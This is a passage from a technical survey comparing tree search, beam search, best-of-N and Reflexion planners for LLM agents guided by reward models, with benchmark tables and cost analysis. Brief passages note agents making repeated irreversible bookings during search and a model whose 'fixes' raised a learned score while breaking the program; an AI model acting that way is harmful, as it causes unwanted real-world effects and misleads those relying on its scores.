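| Depth-first search instead of MCTS | 42 |
| Without the LLM's scores | 37 |

The scores for unfinished attempts mattered far more than the notes, even though the environment also reported whether each final answer was correct. Apparently, even reliable feedback on final answers gives the search too little guidance about which early steps to build on.

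Putta and colleagues faced the same problem with Agent Q, a web agent whose environment returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. They had an LLM rank the proposed actions on each page by how useful they looked, which gave the search some guidance before any attempt had finished. With a base model already trained on agent tasks, MCTS raised the share of correct WebShop purchases from 28.6% to 48.4%, compared with 50.0% for average human shoppers.

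Part of the explanation may be how agents shop without tree search. After Putta and colleagues trained the same model further on its own successes and failures, it almost always picked the best match from the first page of results and rarely clicked through to the next. A planner that gives credit for untried actions will eventually try the Next button.

Agent Q was also tested on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site where a booking takes about 14 steps on average. A Llama 3 70B agent trained on earlier searches completed 81.7% of bookings in single attempts and 95.4% with MCTS. A vision model, GPT-4V, used the history and the final screenshot to judge whether a booking had succeeded. If its verdicts both guided the search and produced the reported success rate, as seems to be the case, some of the improvement may come from bookings it wrongly accepted.

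During search on WebShop, LATS and Agent Q both received the actual results of their finished attempts, while ARMAP's planner has only the learned reward model's estimate. The WebShop gains from LATS and Agent Q are therefore closer to an upper limit for search guided by a learned reward model than to a forecast of its gains.

### Searching web pages with a prompted judge

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) gave their planner no access to the true result. They used best-first search, which keeps a queue of states to explore, called the frontier, and always takes the highest-scoring one. It does not count visits, add an exploration bonus or include a backup step.

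For each state the planner takes from the queue, GPT-4o judges from the screenshots so far whether the agent has succeeded (1), is on the way to success (0.5) or has failed (0). The state's score is the average of 20 judgements. The base model then proposes up to five actions, and the resulting states join the queue with the score of the state they came from. The search stops when a score passes a threshold or after exploring 20 states. The agent then moves to the best state found and, if the task isn't finished, searches again from there.

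One task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without tree search, the agent added the first, returned to the home page and failed to find the second. With tree search, the same base model abandoned unproductive branches, entered a new query and found the second item.

The researchers tested the method on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on self-hosted copies of a classifieds site, a forum and a shop, many of which require the agent to understand images. Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. The largest gain was on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where the rate rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. On tasks that take a person ten or more actions, it rose from 10.2% to 14.9%. The agent was limited to five actions per task, so it probably couldn't complete many of these longer tasks.

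Best-first search always explores the highest-scoring state next, so it depends heavily on each individual score. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search and 37.0% with search that averaged 20 judgements per state. With one judgement per state, search reached 28.5%. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

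Yu and colleagues returned to MCTS and tried to get better scores through debate. Their system, reflective MCTS, calls a vision-language model once to argue that the current page is promising, once to argue that it isn't, and a third time to score the page based on both arguments.

Their second change lets the agent use lessons from earlier tasks. After an attempt, the system looks for the action where the model's score for the next page differed most from the value the search eventually found. If the model scored a page 0.8 and the branches beyond it turned out to be worth 0.2, the difference is 0.6, so that action is a good candidate for study. The model predicts which page the action should have led to, compares the prediction with the real page and writes a note. When the agent later meets a similar task and page, the system adds the note to its prompt.

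On VisualWebArena, reflective MCTS with GPT-4o improved on the previous best results by 6% to 30% in relative terms, depending on the site. For example, that would raise a 20% success rate to between 21.2% and 26%. This result is slightly different in kind from the others because the agent accumulates notes as it works through the benchmark, which gives it an advantage on later tasks over a planner that starts afresh each time.

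### Beam search and the cost of waiting

Beam search is a simpler relative of MCTS. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished attempts, called the beam width, and tries several possible next actions from each. It then scores the extended attempts and keeps only the best. If the beam width is two and the planner tries three actions from each attempt, it scores six extended attempts at each step and drops four. Beam search needs no visit counts or backup, and it can extend all surviving attempts at the same time.

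The drawback of beam search is that it can't return to an attempt it has dropped, such as a correct path that the reward model scored low at step three. MCTS can, because the exploration bonus for a neglected branch keeps growing.

In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, on mathematics problems, MCTS with 12 rollouts generated fewer tokens than beam search with a width of eight and was slightly more accurate. But each MCTS rollout depends on the values left by the previous ones, so the rollouts normally run one after another and the user has to wait.

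When several rollouts run at once in the example with products A and B, every worker that reads the tree before the first one returns its result will get the same numbers and choose B. Kim and colleagues adapted a solution that counts a visit as soon as a worker starts. Once one worker has started on B, the parent has 11 visits and B has three. At $c = 1$, B's total falls to 1.27 and A's rises to 1.29, so the next worker goes to A. Their formula also includes the probability that the base model assigns to each action, but the correction works the same way.

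They also stop searches that have little chance of success. Their score for an attempt is the product of its step scores, which lie between 0 and 1, so another step can never raise it. An attempt with step scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 has a total of about 0.23. If the system accepts only answers above 0.3, adding steps to this attempt can't produce an acceptable answer, and the search can end when the same is true of every open branch. Only about 5% of searches on MATH500 met this condition, so Kim and colleagues relaxed it by ignoring branches with a poor first step when they check whether to stop.

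Together with a scheduler that gives the freed capacity to other searches, these changes cut 99th-percentile latency by a factor of up to 2.83 compared with ordinary MCTS, without reducing accuracy. An agent would probably gain less, because every parallel worker needs its own copy of the environment and faster scheduling of the language model doesn't make web pages load sooner. The stopping rule also fails for a score like ARMAP's, which can rise as well as fall during an attempt.

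A search also wastes effort when its branches are nearly identical, which often happens when one model proposes them all. *SYMPHONY* uses several language models and chooses one for each expansion using a formula much like the one MCTS uses to choose branches. The formula favors models that have produced good branches, with a bonus for those that have been used less. *SYMPHONY* needed fewer expansions to reach correct solutions.

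Its method of discounting uncertain scores is less convincing. The evaluating model gives a value $Z$ and a confidence $C$ between 0 and 1, and the search uses

$$R = Z\,\big(1 + C\ln C + (1-C)\ln(1-C)\big)$$

A value of 0.8 becomes 0.64 with a confidence of 0.95, and 0.25 with a confidence of 0.5. Reducing the less confident score further is sensible, but the formula is symmetric, so a confidence of 0.05 also gives 0.64. A score with almost no confidence behind it is therefore reduced by the same amount as one that is nearly certain.

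The simplest way to save money is to search less. Koh and colleagues allow up to 20 states for each step the agent takes, which can mean 20 times as many model calls as an agent without search. *WebOperator* (2025), a later tree search for web agents that also uses GPT-4o, limits the whole task to 20 steps, with three candidate actions at a time and a frontier of four.

### Returning to an earlier state

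Tree search has to return the environment to points partway through an attempt, often many times, whereas best-of-N starts each attempt in a fresh copy.

Zhou and colleagues point out that returning to an earlier state is easy when a language model is only reasoning in text, because the planner can paste the earlier text back into the prompt. For a shopping agent, pasting the text back restores its history but not the contents of its basket. LATS assumes that the environment can return to earlier states, which Zhou and colleagues list among its main limitations.

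If the environment can't save and reload a state, the planner can reset the environment and repeat the actions that led to that state. Koh and colleagues did this on their copies of websites instead of using the browser's back button, which can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

Replaying actions takes longer as the tree grows deeper. To try five actions from a page four clicks from the start, the planner needs up to four resets and 16 repeated clicks on top of the five new ones. To reduce this work, Koh and colleagues give each new state the score of the page before it, so the planner visits a new page only if that page reaches the front of the queue.

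Replay can also fail on a live shopping site, because the third search result may be a different product a minute later, or another customer may have bought the last pair of sneakers. The tree then contains a score for a page that no longer exists. A planner can detect some of these changes by saving each page and comparing it with the next visit, but it can't restore the old page.

Purchases and messages are harder still to undo, because resetting the browser doesn't cancel an order or withdraw an email. On OpenTable, a successful attempt ended with clicking the button that completes the reservation, so a search that ran several attempts to the end could make several bookings. Putta and colleagues warn that a searching agent may make many mistakes that are difficult to reverse, and suggest that live sites may need a different search strategy.

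Koh and colleagues propose a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive and stops the search from trying them. A developer who already knows which pages are dangerous can block them with fixed rules. Koh and colleagues argue that tree search is safer than best-of-N in this respect, because best-of-N must complete all its attempts before comparing them.

That argument holds for searches that score unfinished attempts. Such a search can compare several baskets, each one click away from a purchase, and click Buy only in the best one. A search that relies on complete rollouts would place an order in each one, as best-of-N would. Tree search also executes many more actions than a single attempt, so a classifier that misses even a small share of destructive actions is more likely to miss at least one.

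### Simulating the outcome instead

Instead of executing an action, a planner can ask a language model to predict the result. WebDreamer, which Gu, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this on websites. Chen and colleagues describe it as a way to bypass irreversible actions, in which an LLM predicts the results and a prompted judge scores them. For example, the agent can evaluate clicking Buy without making a purchase.

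The tree search may choose a plan that works on the website the model predicts but not on the real one. A language model can easily predict that clicking Buy leads to an order confirmation. But it can only guess which products a query will return or whether the black-and-blue version is in stock, and the choice often depends on these facts. Each further simulated step builds on the previous guess, including any errors in it.

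An earlier system, RAP, used MCTS with outcomes predicted by the language model, and its results give some evidence of how much simulation hurts performance. On the HumanEval programming problems, Zhou and colleagues measured 63.1% for RAP and 83.8% for LATS, both with GPT-3.5. LATS ran its programs on tests the model had written and used the results. It also wrote notes after failures, so the real feedback may not explain the whole difference. Programs can run safely in a sandbox, so there is no need to simulate them. The choice is less clear on a live website, where search may be impossible without an imperfect simulation.

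### Looking one step ahead

The remaining option is to compare possible actions before each step and never backtrack. The base model proposes several actions, a reward model scores them before any of them runs, and the agent executes only the highest-scoring one. This works even when the agent can't save, reset or replay the environment.

The scorer has to rate an action before its result is available, so it needs good training. In *QLASS*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) did the tree search beforehand, in training environments where the agent could return to earlier steps. The agent built a tree of attempts for each training task, and the environment supplied the true reward at the end of each attempt. To keep the trees small, the agent branched only during the first few steps and stopped expanding any branch that had ended with a reward of zero.

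The value of each action then comes from the best continuation in the tree:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward, which is usually zero until the end of the task, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. AgentRM built similar trees but averaged the results, so a product page whose continuations were worth 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0 got 0.625. With no discount, taking the maximum instead would give it 1.

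Keeping the maximum is safer here than in ARMAP because the rewards are true. A value of 1 means that the agent found a way to complete the task from that page. The agent may not find it again, so the values are optimistic for an agent that still makes mistakes.

Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict these values and used it to choose each action on new tasks. It improved agents on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and remained effective when the researchers removed almost half of the annotated data.

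An ablation by Koh and colleagues roughly shows how much a planner loses by looking only one step ahead. On the subset where full search raised success from 24.5% to 37.0%, a search with five candidate actions reached 32.0% at a depth of one and 35.0% at a depth of two. More than half of the benefit therefore came from comparing the immediate alternatives. With three candidates, a depth of one reached only 26.0%, so the number of candidates mattered as much as the depth.

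These figures are probably too favourable for an environment where the agent can't return to an earlier state. Koh and colleagues' planner could visit a page, score it, and go back if the score was low. Without that option, an agent has to score actions before taking them and, if it chooses wrongly, recover from wherever it ends up.

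## The three planners with the same base model and reward model

LATS, Agent Q and the other tree searches used different base models, scorers and budgets, so we can't tell from their results whether a tree search beats ten independent attempts when everything else stays the same. ARMAP is closer to a controlled comparison, because Chen and colleagues ran best-of-N, Reflexion and MCTS with the same four base models and one set of learned reward models.

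### ARMAP's main results

The base models were open-weight LLMs from 2024 with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. A planner could explore at most 10 trajectories per task on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and at most 100 on the Game of 24. The table gives average scores for WebShop and ScienceWorld, and the percentage of puzzles solved for the Game of 24.

| Base model | Planner | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | Game of 24 | Average |
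|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Greedy | 50.4 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 6.0 | 37.5 |
| | Reflexion | 56.5 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 | 43.5 |
| | Best-of-N | 62.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 19.0 | 46.1 |
| | MCTS | 66.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 24.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 8B | Greedy | 57.7 | 29.9 | 23.8 | 2.0 | 28.9 |
| | Reflexion | 58.3 | 31.2 | 28.0 | 6.0 | 31.3 |
| | Best-of-N | 59.3 | 35.7 | 28.1 | 11.0 | 34.1 |
| | MCTS | 60.2 | 32.5 | 24.9 | 9.0 | 32.6 |
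| Mistral 7B | Greedy | 37.2 | 21.1 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| | Reflexion | 54.1 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 2.0 | 25.6 |
| | Best-of-N | 54.4 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 2.0 | 26.4 |
| | MCTS | 58.2 | 30.0 | 23.4 | 4.0 | 29.6 |
| Phi 3.8B | Greedy | 42.4 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 17.5 |
| | Reflexion | 53.3 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 21.9 |
| | Best-of-N | 52.1 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 26.5 |
| | MCTS | 53.7 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 10.0 | 30.0 |

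The last column is the average across the three environments, with the two ScienceWorld splits averaged first so that each environment has equal weight. For Llama 70B with MCTS, the two splits average 57.05, and the mean of 66.8, 57.05 and 24.0 is 49.3.

All 48 results with a planner are higher than the greedy result for the same model and tasks. Seven of the margins are under a point, but it is very unlikely that all 48 would favor the planners by chance, so search guided by these reward models seems to help.

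The next table shows how much of the gain depends on the choice of planner. It lists each planner's average gain over greedy decoding and the further gain from using MCTS instead of best-of-N.

| Base model | Reflexion over greedy | Best-of-N over greedy | MCTS over greedy | MCTS over best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 6.0 | 8.6 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 8B | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.7 | −1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
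| Phi 3.8B | 4.4 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

Averaged over the four models, best-of-N adds 7.4 points to greedy decoding and MCTS adds another 2.1. So best-of-N, the simplest planner, achieves more than three quarters of the gain from tree search without ever having to return the environment to an earlier state.

Greedy decoding is also a slightly odd baseline for best-of-N, which chooses among random samples. On WebShop, Mistral scores 37.2 with one greedy attempt but only 17.7 with one sampled attempt. If best-of-N draws its attempts the same way, choosing among ten of them roughly triples the score to 54.4, but more than half of that gain only recovers the points lost by sampling instead of decoding greedily.

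Chen and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models improve more depends on the baseline. Compared with a single sampled attempt, the three planners add an average of 15.0 points for Mistral, 10.9 for Phi and 8.3 for Llama 70B. Compared with greedy decoding, Llama 70B gains the most, at 8.8 points, followed by Phi at 8.6 and Mistral at 7.7.

### Where the order breaks

MCTS has the highest average for three of the four base models. Chen and colleagues suggest MCTS is better at finding high-reward trajectories and exploring neglected ones. But with Llama 8B, best-of-N beats MCTS on both ScienceWorld splits and on the Game of 24, and it's not obvious why a model of middling ability would be the exception.

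With Llama 70B on ScienceWorld, Reflexion scores highest on the seen split (59.0) and best-of-N scores highest on the unseen split (57.0). These leads mean little, because all the results on each split, including greedy decoding, are within two points of one another. One possible reason for the small differences is that ARMAP ends every trajectory after ten actions. Xia and colleagues put the average length of a ScienceWorld task at 15 turns, so some tasks may be impossible for any planner to finish in ten. Such a limit would hold back the strongest base model most.

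The environments differ more than the planners do. This table averages the four base models, again combining the ScienceWorld splits.

| Environment | Greedy score | Gain from Reflexion | Gain from best-of-N | Gain from MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 46.9 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 27.8 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Game of 24 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

The order is the same in all three environments, but the gains for individual models vary widely. MCTS raises Llama 70B's score by 16.4 points on WebShop and 18.0 on the Game of 24, but by only 0.9 on ScienceWorld. Phi gains the most on ScienceWorld, at 18.3 points, compared with 11.3 on WebShop and 7.9 on the Game of 24. An average over three environments is therefore a poor guide to how a planner will perform in another one.

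Chen and colleagues ran smaller tests without tree search in two other environments. On two splits of ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, greedy decoding completed 18% and 30% of tasks, Reflexion 22% and 35%, and best-of-N 30% and 45%. On AgentClinic, which simulates medical decisions, best-of-N raised the score from 14.0 to 44.3, by far the largest gain in the paper.

For Phi on the seen split of ScienceWorld, replacing a prompted Llama 70B with the trained reward model raised the score from 26.5 to 28.3 with MCTS and from 16.0 to 20.0 with best-of-N. Switching from best-of-N to MCTS added 8 to 10 points, while switching to the trained reward model added 2 to 4. In the main results, MCTS had its largest lead over best-of-N with this base model and split, so the planner probably matters less elsewhere.

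### How fair is the comparison?

Planners limited to ten trajectories can still generate different numbers of actions. Suppose a shopping task takes five actions. Best-of-N with ten attempts generates 50 actions and scores ten finished trajectories. ARMAP's MCTS considers up to ten actions at each state, so a single path through five states could already require 50 proposed actions. Chen and colleagues report how many tokens they used to create the training data but not how many each planner used, so the paper doesn't show whether best-of-N would have caught up with MCTS if given the same number of tokens.

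Reflexion probably used the fewest trajectories. It can stop early, and it was limited to ten trials even on the Game of 24, where the general limit was 100. With Llama 70B it solved 16 puzzles, compared with 19 for best-of-N. If best-of-N used its full allowance, Reflexion achieved this good result with at most a tenth as many trajectories.

Reflexion's separately set thresholds may have helped it, but its fallback rules, which ignore the scores, probably hurt it. The comparison therefore tests one rather awkward version of Reflexion.

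The reward model isn't quite the same for all planners either. On WebShop, best-of-N used a version saved after 1,100 training steps, while Reflexion and MCTS used one saved after 1,200. Chen and colleagues don't explain why. The extra 100 steps probably make little difference, but if the team chose whichever version worked best for each planner on the test tasks, all the WebShop results would be somewhat too high.

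The paper also gives no error bars. On the Game of 24, a percentage point is one puzzle out of 100, and a success rate near 20% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

or four points. MCTS led best-of-N by five puzzles with Llama 70B, and those five puzzles account for half of its 3.2-point lead in the overall average. The planners faced the same puzzles, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than two separate samples would be, but five puzzles is still a small lead.

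The other half of MCTS's lead over best-of-N comes from WebShop and looks more solid, because it was about five points with the ordinary target and with both modified ones. MCTS scored 65.5 and best-of-N 60.3 with the length penalty, and they scored 62.4 and 57.5 with the price penalty.

### Five attempts or a beam of five

Xia and colleagues' AgentRM allows a second comparison with a fixed reward model, between best-of-5 and beam search. The beam search kept five unfinished attempts and tried five next actions from each. Both planners used Llama 3 8B as the base model and the reward model trained on explicit step values.

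| Environment | Test tasks | Best-of-5 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop* | 200 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| ALFWorld* | 134 | 67.7 | 72.4 |
| ScienceWorld* | 90 | 50.1 | 51.7 |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 112 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Jericho (text games) | 20 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| PDDL (planning games) | 60 | 33.3 | 41.4 |
| Maze | 25 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| Tool queries | 60 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
| Tool operation | 40 | 43.9 | 40.6 |
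| Overall, weighted by number of tasks | | 61.5 | 63.3 |

The asterisks mark the three environments that the reward model had seen in training. Beam search did better on all three. On the other six, it did better on two and worse on four.

The overall gain of 1.8 points depends heavily on the weighting, since WebShop and ALFWorld supply almost half of the tasks. If every environment counts equally, the averages are 57.8 and 58.0. Perhaps scores for unfinished attempts generalize less well to new environments than scores for finished ones, which would hurt beam search more. The evidence for this is weak because some of the test sets are so small that the eight-point loss on Maze amounts to two mazes.

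The results are clearer for a base model that Xia and colleagues fine-tuned on expert demonstrations from the three training environments. These scores aren't comparable with the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld scores above, which come from different versions of those environments.

| Planner | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Best-of-5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
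| Beam search | 75.3 | 96.3 | 82.6 |

As in ARMAP, choosing among complete attempts gives most of the improvement, and the more complex search adds a smaller amount. The 1.5-point difference on ALFWorld is only two chores out of 134. The 6.5-point difference on ScienceWorld is harder to dismiss. ScienceWorld's tasks are the longest of the three, so dropping a bad attempt early may well help more there.

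But beam search also sampled five times as many actions, 25 at every step compared with five for best-of-5. On a ten-step task, that is 250 actions instead of 50, enough for best-of-25. Beam search also needed 25 scores per step, while best-of-5 scores each attempt once. On the PDDL games, where beam search gained the most, Xia and colleagues found that best-of-N kept improving as they added attempts. Some of the eight-point gain may therefore have come from the extra samples.

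### Success for the tokens spent

Yu and colleagues measured token use directly when they ran reflective MCTS, their tree search with debate and notes from earlier tasks, on VisualWebArena's 234 classifieds tasks. GPT-4o proposed the actions and was also prompted for the scores, so the experiment used no trained reward model.

A single attempt succeeded on 28.6% of the tasks. Tree search raised the success rate to 35.0%, 37.6%, 43.6% and 47.5% with 2, 5, 10 and 15 nodes per tree. The 15-node search used around 12 times as many tokens as a single attempt. Over a similar range of token budgets, best-of-N reached 32.5%, 35.0%, 37.6% and 38.9%. Tree search's lead grew from 2.5 to 8.6 percentage points, and it was still improving steadily as best-of-N levelled off.

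This is the strongest evidence for tree search among the comparisons that count tokens, but the search had advantages besides its tree. For example, it used notes from earlier tasks, which best-of-N did not get. In a separate test on the same site, MCTS without notes or debate scored 37.6%, using 7.2 times the tokens of a single attempt. Best-of-N also reached 37.6%, at the third of its four budgets. When Yu and colleagues removed the notes from the full system across all 910 tasks, success fell from 33.7% to 30.2%. The tree alone probably gives a much smaller advantage than the two curves show.

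Every tree search in the same experiments could try up to five actions per state, look five steps ahead and spend five minutes on each decision, but their token use still differed widely. On the three VisualWebArena sites, plain MCTS used 7 to 10 times the tokens of a single attempt, while best-first search used 4 to 5 times. MCTS scored 3.8 points higher than best-first search on the classifieds site and 1.9 points higher on the forum. On the shopping site, MCTS used 8.9 times the tokens of a single attempt and scored 29.4%, slightly below the 30.3% that best-first search reached with 5.1 times.

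Token counts don't measure waiting time, which depends heavily on the software around the model. Yu and colleagues modified the browser Koh and colleagues had used for their tree search to process pages in parallel and reuse the results when the search returned to a page. On a sample of 20 tasks, the average time per task fell from 33 minutes to 10, with the same search and the same 45% success rate.

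### Starting afresh or revising

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) compares planners given equal numbers of model calls. Each node in its search tree is a complete solution to a programming problem. Adding a branch at the root means writing a solution from scratch, and adding one lower down means revising an earlier solution after seeing how it did. Best-of-N therefore only widens the tree, while a single chain of revisions, much like Reflexion, only deepens it.

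Standard MCTS adds a fixed number of branches each time, five in this experiment. Misaki and colleagues' method, adaptive branching MCTS, decides at every node whether to write something new or to continue with what is already there. One version describes the likely score of each option with a beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. After scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, its two parameters are

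$$\alpha = 0.5 + \sum_i r_i, \qquad \beta = 0.5 + \sum_i (1 - r_i)$$

and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The planner draws a random number from each option's distribution and follows the higher one, a technique called Thompson sampling.

Suppose three new programs passed 20%, 30% and 40% of the available tests, while two revisions passed 60% and 80%. For new programs, $\alpha = 1.4$ and $\beta = 2.6$, with a mean of 0.35. For revisions, $\alpha = 1.9$ and $\beta = 1.1$, with a mean of 0.63. The planner will usually revise again, but about one time in five the draw for a new program is higher, and the planner writes a new program instead. With more data the distributions narrow, and the option with the lower mean is chosen less often unless the two options perform about equally well.

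Misaki and colleagues tested the method on Code Contest, a set of competitive programming problems, with up to 128 calls to GPT-4o or 512 to DeepSeek-V3. They scored programs during the search by the share of public tests passed, and used separate hidden tests to judge whether the final program was correct. With GPT-4o, every version of the adaptive method beat both best-of-N and standard MCTS at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods performed about the same up to 64 calls, and the adaptive versions did better only beyond that.

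They also ran DeepSeek-V3 on three machine-learning competitions with up to 128 calls, using results on held-out data as the score. The adaptive method generally did better than best-of-N with large budgets, though a version of it ended up slightly behind on one of the three competitions.

ARMAP's limit of ten trajectories is well below the budget at which the methods' scores diverged with DeepSeek-V3, and may be too small for clever allocation to help. But the scores in the DeepSeek-V3 experiments came from running programs, and Misaki and colleagues list the need for a reliable scorer among the method's limitations. If a learned reward model overrated one program, the planner would keep revising it.

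The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of compute. A revision prompt includes the earlier solution and its test results, so it is longer than the prompt for a fresh attempt.

### Comparisons at equal cost in 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to correct for such differences. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) points out that a tree search can use several times as many tokens as other methods to produce the same number of finished candidates. To keep token use in a similar range on Qwen3 14B, it compares best-of-N with ten candidates to MCTS with four. At that ratio, if both methods produced ten trajectories, best-of-N would use less than half as many tokens as MCTS.

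*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Every method gets 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem, and the search ends when they run out. Qwen3 32B runs with its reasoning mode off because reasoning would use much of the budget. This is a difficulty for tree search with current models, since reasoning at length before every action leaves room for only a few branches.

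*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) finds that Reflexion performs worse than repeated sampling when both generate the same number of tokens, at least with small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, also performs worse. The paper counts only generated tokens, which is the measure most favourable to these sequential methods. Reflexion would compare even less well on waiting time, because its rounds can't run in parallel.

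This agrees with Reflexion's last place in ARMAP for all four base models, although the limits on trials and the fallback rules there may also have contributed. The Terminal-Bench results suggest that the finding doesn't extend to every model and every kind of feedback, since notes helped much stronger models there once reliable tests could confirm a success.

Work on program search has the same accounting problem. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and repeatedly asks an LLM to improve the better ones. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) measures how many tokens each strategy uses per proposal and repeats the comparison with independent sampling at equal token counts. It also reruns the candidate programs. On one task, rerunning them eliminated a fivefold headline improvement and the ranking of strategies based on it.

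*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) includes a version of Misaki and colleagues' adaptive search in a token-matched study. Under the benchmark's official rules, the adaptive search scored one point below a baseline called independent refinement. This is effectively a tie, since most of the searches score above 1,000. The result is less favorable to adaptive search than the original comparison, which was by model calls.

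None of these 2026 studies uses a learned reward model with an agent that acts in an environment like WebShop, so their measures of compute may not transfer directly. An agent reads the current page and its history before every action, so input accounts for a larger share of its compute than for a model solving a mathematics problem. Best-of-N repeats that reading in every attempt. A tree search can often request several candidate actions after reading a page once, so its extra branches use less compute than the number of actions suggests. But it then has to execute those actions and reload earlier pages, which the token counts don't include.

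## How accurate the reward model must be before complex search pays

Tree search beat best-of-N in some of these comparisons and lost in others, but none of them controlled how accurate the scores were. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) ran three planners on the same base model and set how often the scorer was right.

### Setting the accuracy by hand

The base model was CodeLlama 13B, an open-weight coding model. It wrote SQL queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset, and short Python programs for 500 GSM8K word problems. Each SQL clause or line of Python counted as a step.

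The simplest planner, re-ranking, was best-of-N with five samples. Iterative correction resembled Reflexion without the written notes. In each of up to ten rounds, the base model revised the highest-scoring program so far. The loop stopped early if a score passed 0.99 or failed to improve three times in a row. Tree search extended the highest-scoring partial program by one step, let the base model finish the program, and gave the step the highest score among the finished programs.

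To control the scorer, the researchers began with an oracle. On GSM8K its score $s$ was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a database query, $s$ measured how closely the first five rows of the result matched the correct ones. The simulated scorer then returned

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} s & \text{with probability } \tau \\ 1-s & \text{with probability } 1-\tau \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, the scorer gets one verdict in ten wrong. When scores are only 0 or 1, $\tau$ is also the probability that a correct program outranks a wrong one, counting a tie as half. A scorer with $\tau = 0.5$ therefore does no better than chance.

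Best-of-5 improved steadily as the scorer's accuracy, $\tau$, rose. On the database tasks, all three planners beat a single greedy attempt only once the scorer was about 80% accurate. Tree search did worse than the other two planners at 80% or below, then improved sharply at 90% and began to outperform them. Iterative correction performed mostly the same as best-of-5 until the scorer was perfect.

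Even with a perfect scorer, tree search didn't always do best. On Bird, it answered 29.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.7% for iterative correction, though the difference isn't statistically significant. Iterative correction got 25 questions right that tree search got wrong. In 12 of them, tree search chose the wrong partial query from several with equal scores. This can easily happen early in a search, when the planner hasn't yet found a correct query and every step scores 0.

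### Results with real scorers

For a realistic test, Chen and colleagues asked LLMs whether each program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The LLMs were poor judges at first. Given one correct and one wrong query for the same question, CodeLlama 13B preferred the correct one 58.2% of the time on Spider and 49.4% on Bird. In half of 50 sampled Bird pairs that it misranked, it had preferred a query that wouldn't run.

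To improve the scorer, the researchers ran each query, gave a score of 0 to any that failed, and showed the scorer the first rows returned by the others. This raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned CodeLlama 13B scorer from 69.7% to 88.5% on Spider and from 62.1% to 85.1% on Bird. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with each scorer. A single greedy attempt got 62.3% on Spider and 16.0% on Bird.

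| Scorer | Spider: best-of-5 | Spider: correction | Spider: tree search | Bird: best-of-5 | Bird: correction | Bird: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama, query only | 61.5 | 51.7 | 56.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5, with execution results | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama, with execution results | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
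| Oracle | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |

On Spider, best-of-5 with the best real scorer came within a point of its accuracy with the oracle, so a better scorer could have added at most a point. The other two planners reached about 76% with the oracle, which means they found correct queries that five independent samples had missed. With the real scorer, they scored eight or nine points lower and finished below best-of-5.

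Iterative correction and tree search also took much longer. On Bird, with this scorer, best-of-5 took about 16 seconds per question, iterative correction 85 and tree search 266. Most of the tree search's time went on finishing programs so that the scorer could judge them. The researchers had also tried the faster option of scoring unfinished programs, but the LLMs judged these poorly.

When CodeLlama scored its own GSM8K programs without running them, iterative correction reached only 10.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for a greedy attempt. Asked to fix a program, the model copied it and added an explanation in ordinary English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the score, but the program no longer ran. Running the programs before scoring them raised accuracy to 42.2%.

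### Correct answers found and then lost

Using the best scorer for each dataset, Chen and colleagues then looked at the questions that best-of-5 got right and a more complex planner got wrong. They divided the planner's errors into cases where the scorer preferred a wrong program to a correct one and cases where the planner never found a correct program.

| Dataset | Planner | Scoring errors | Correct program never found |
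|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Correction | 29 | 8 |
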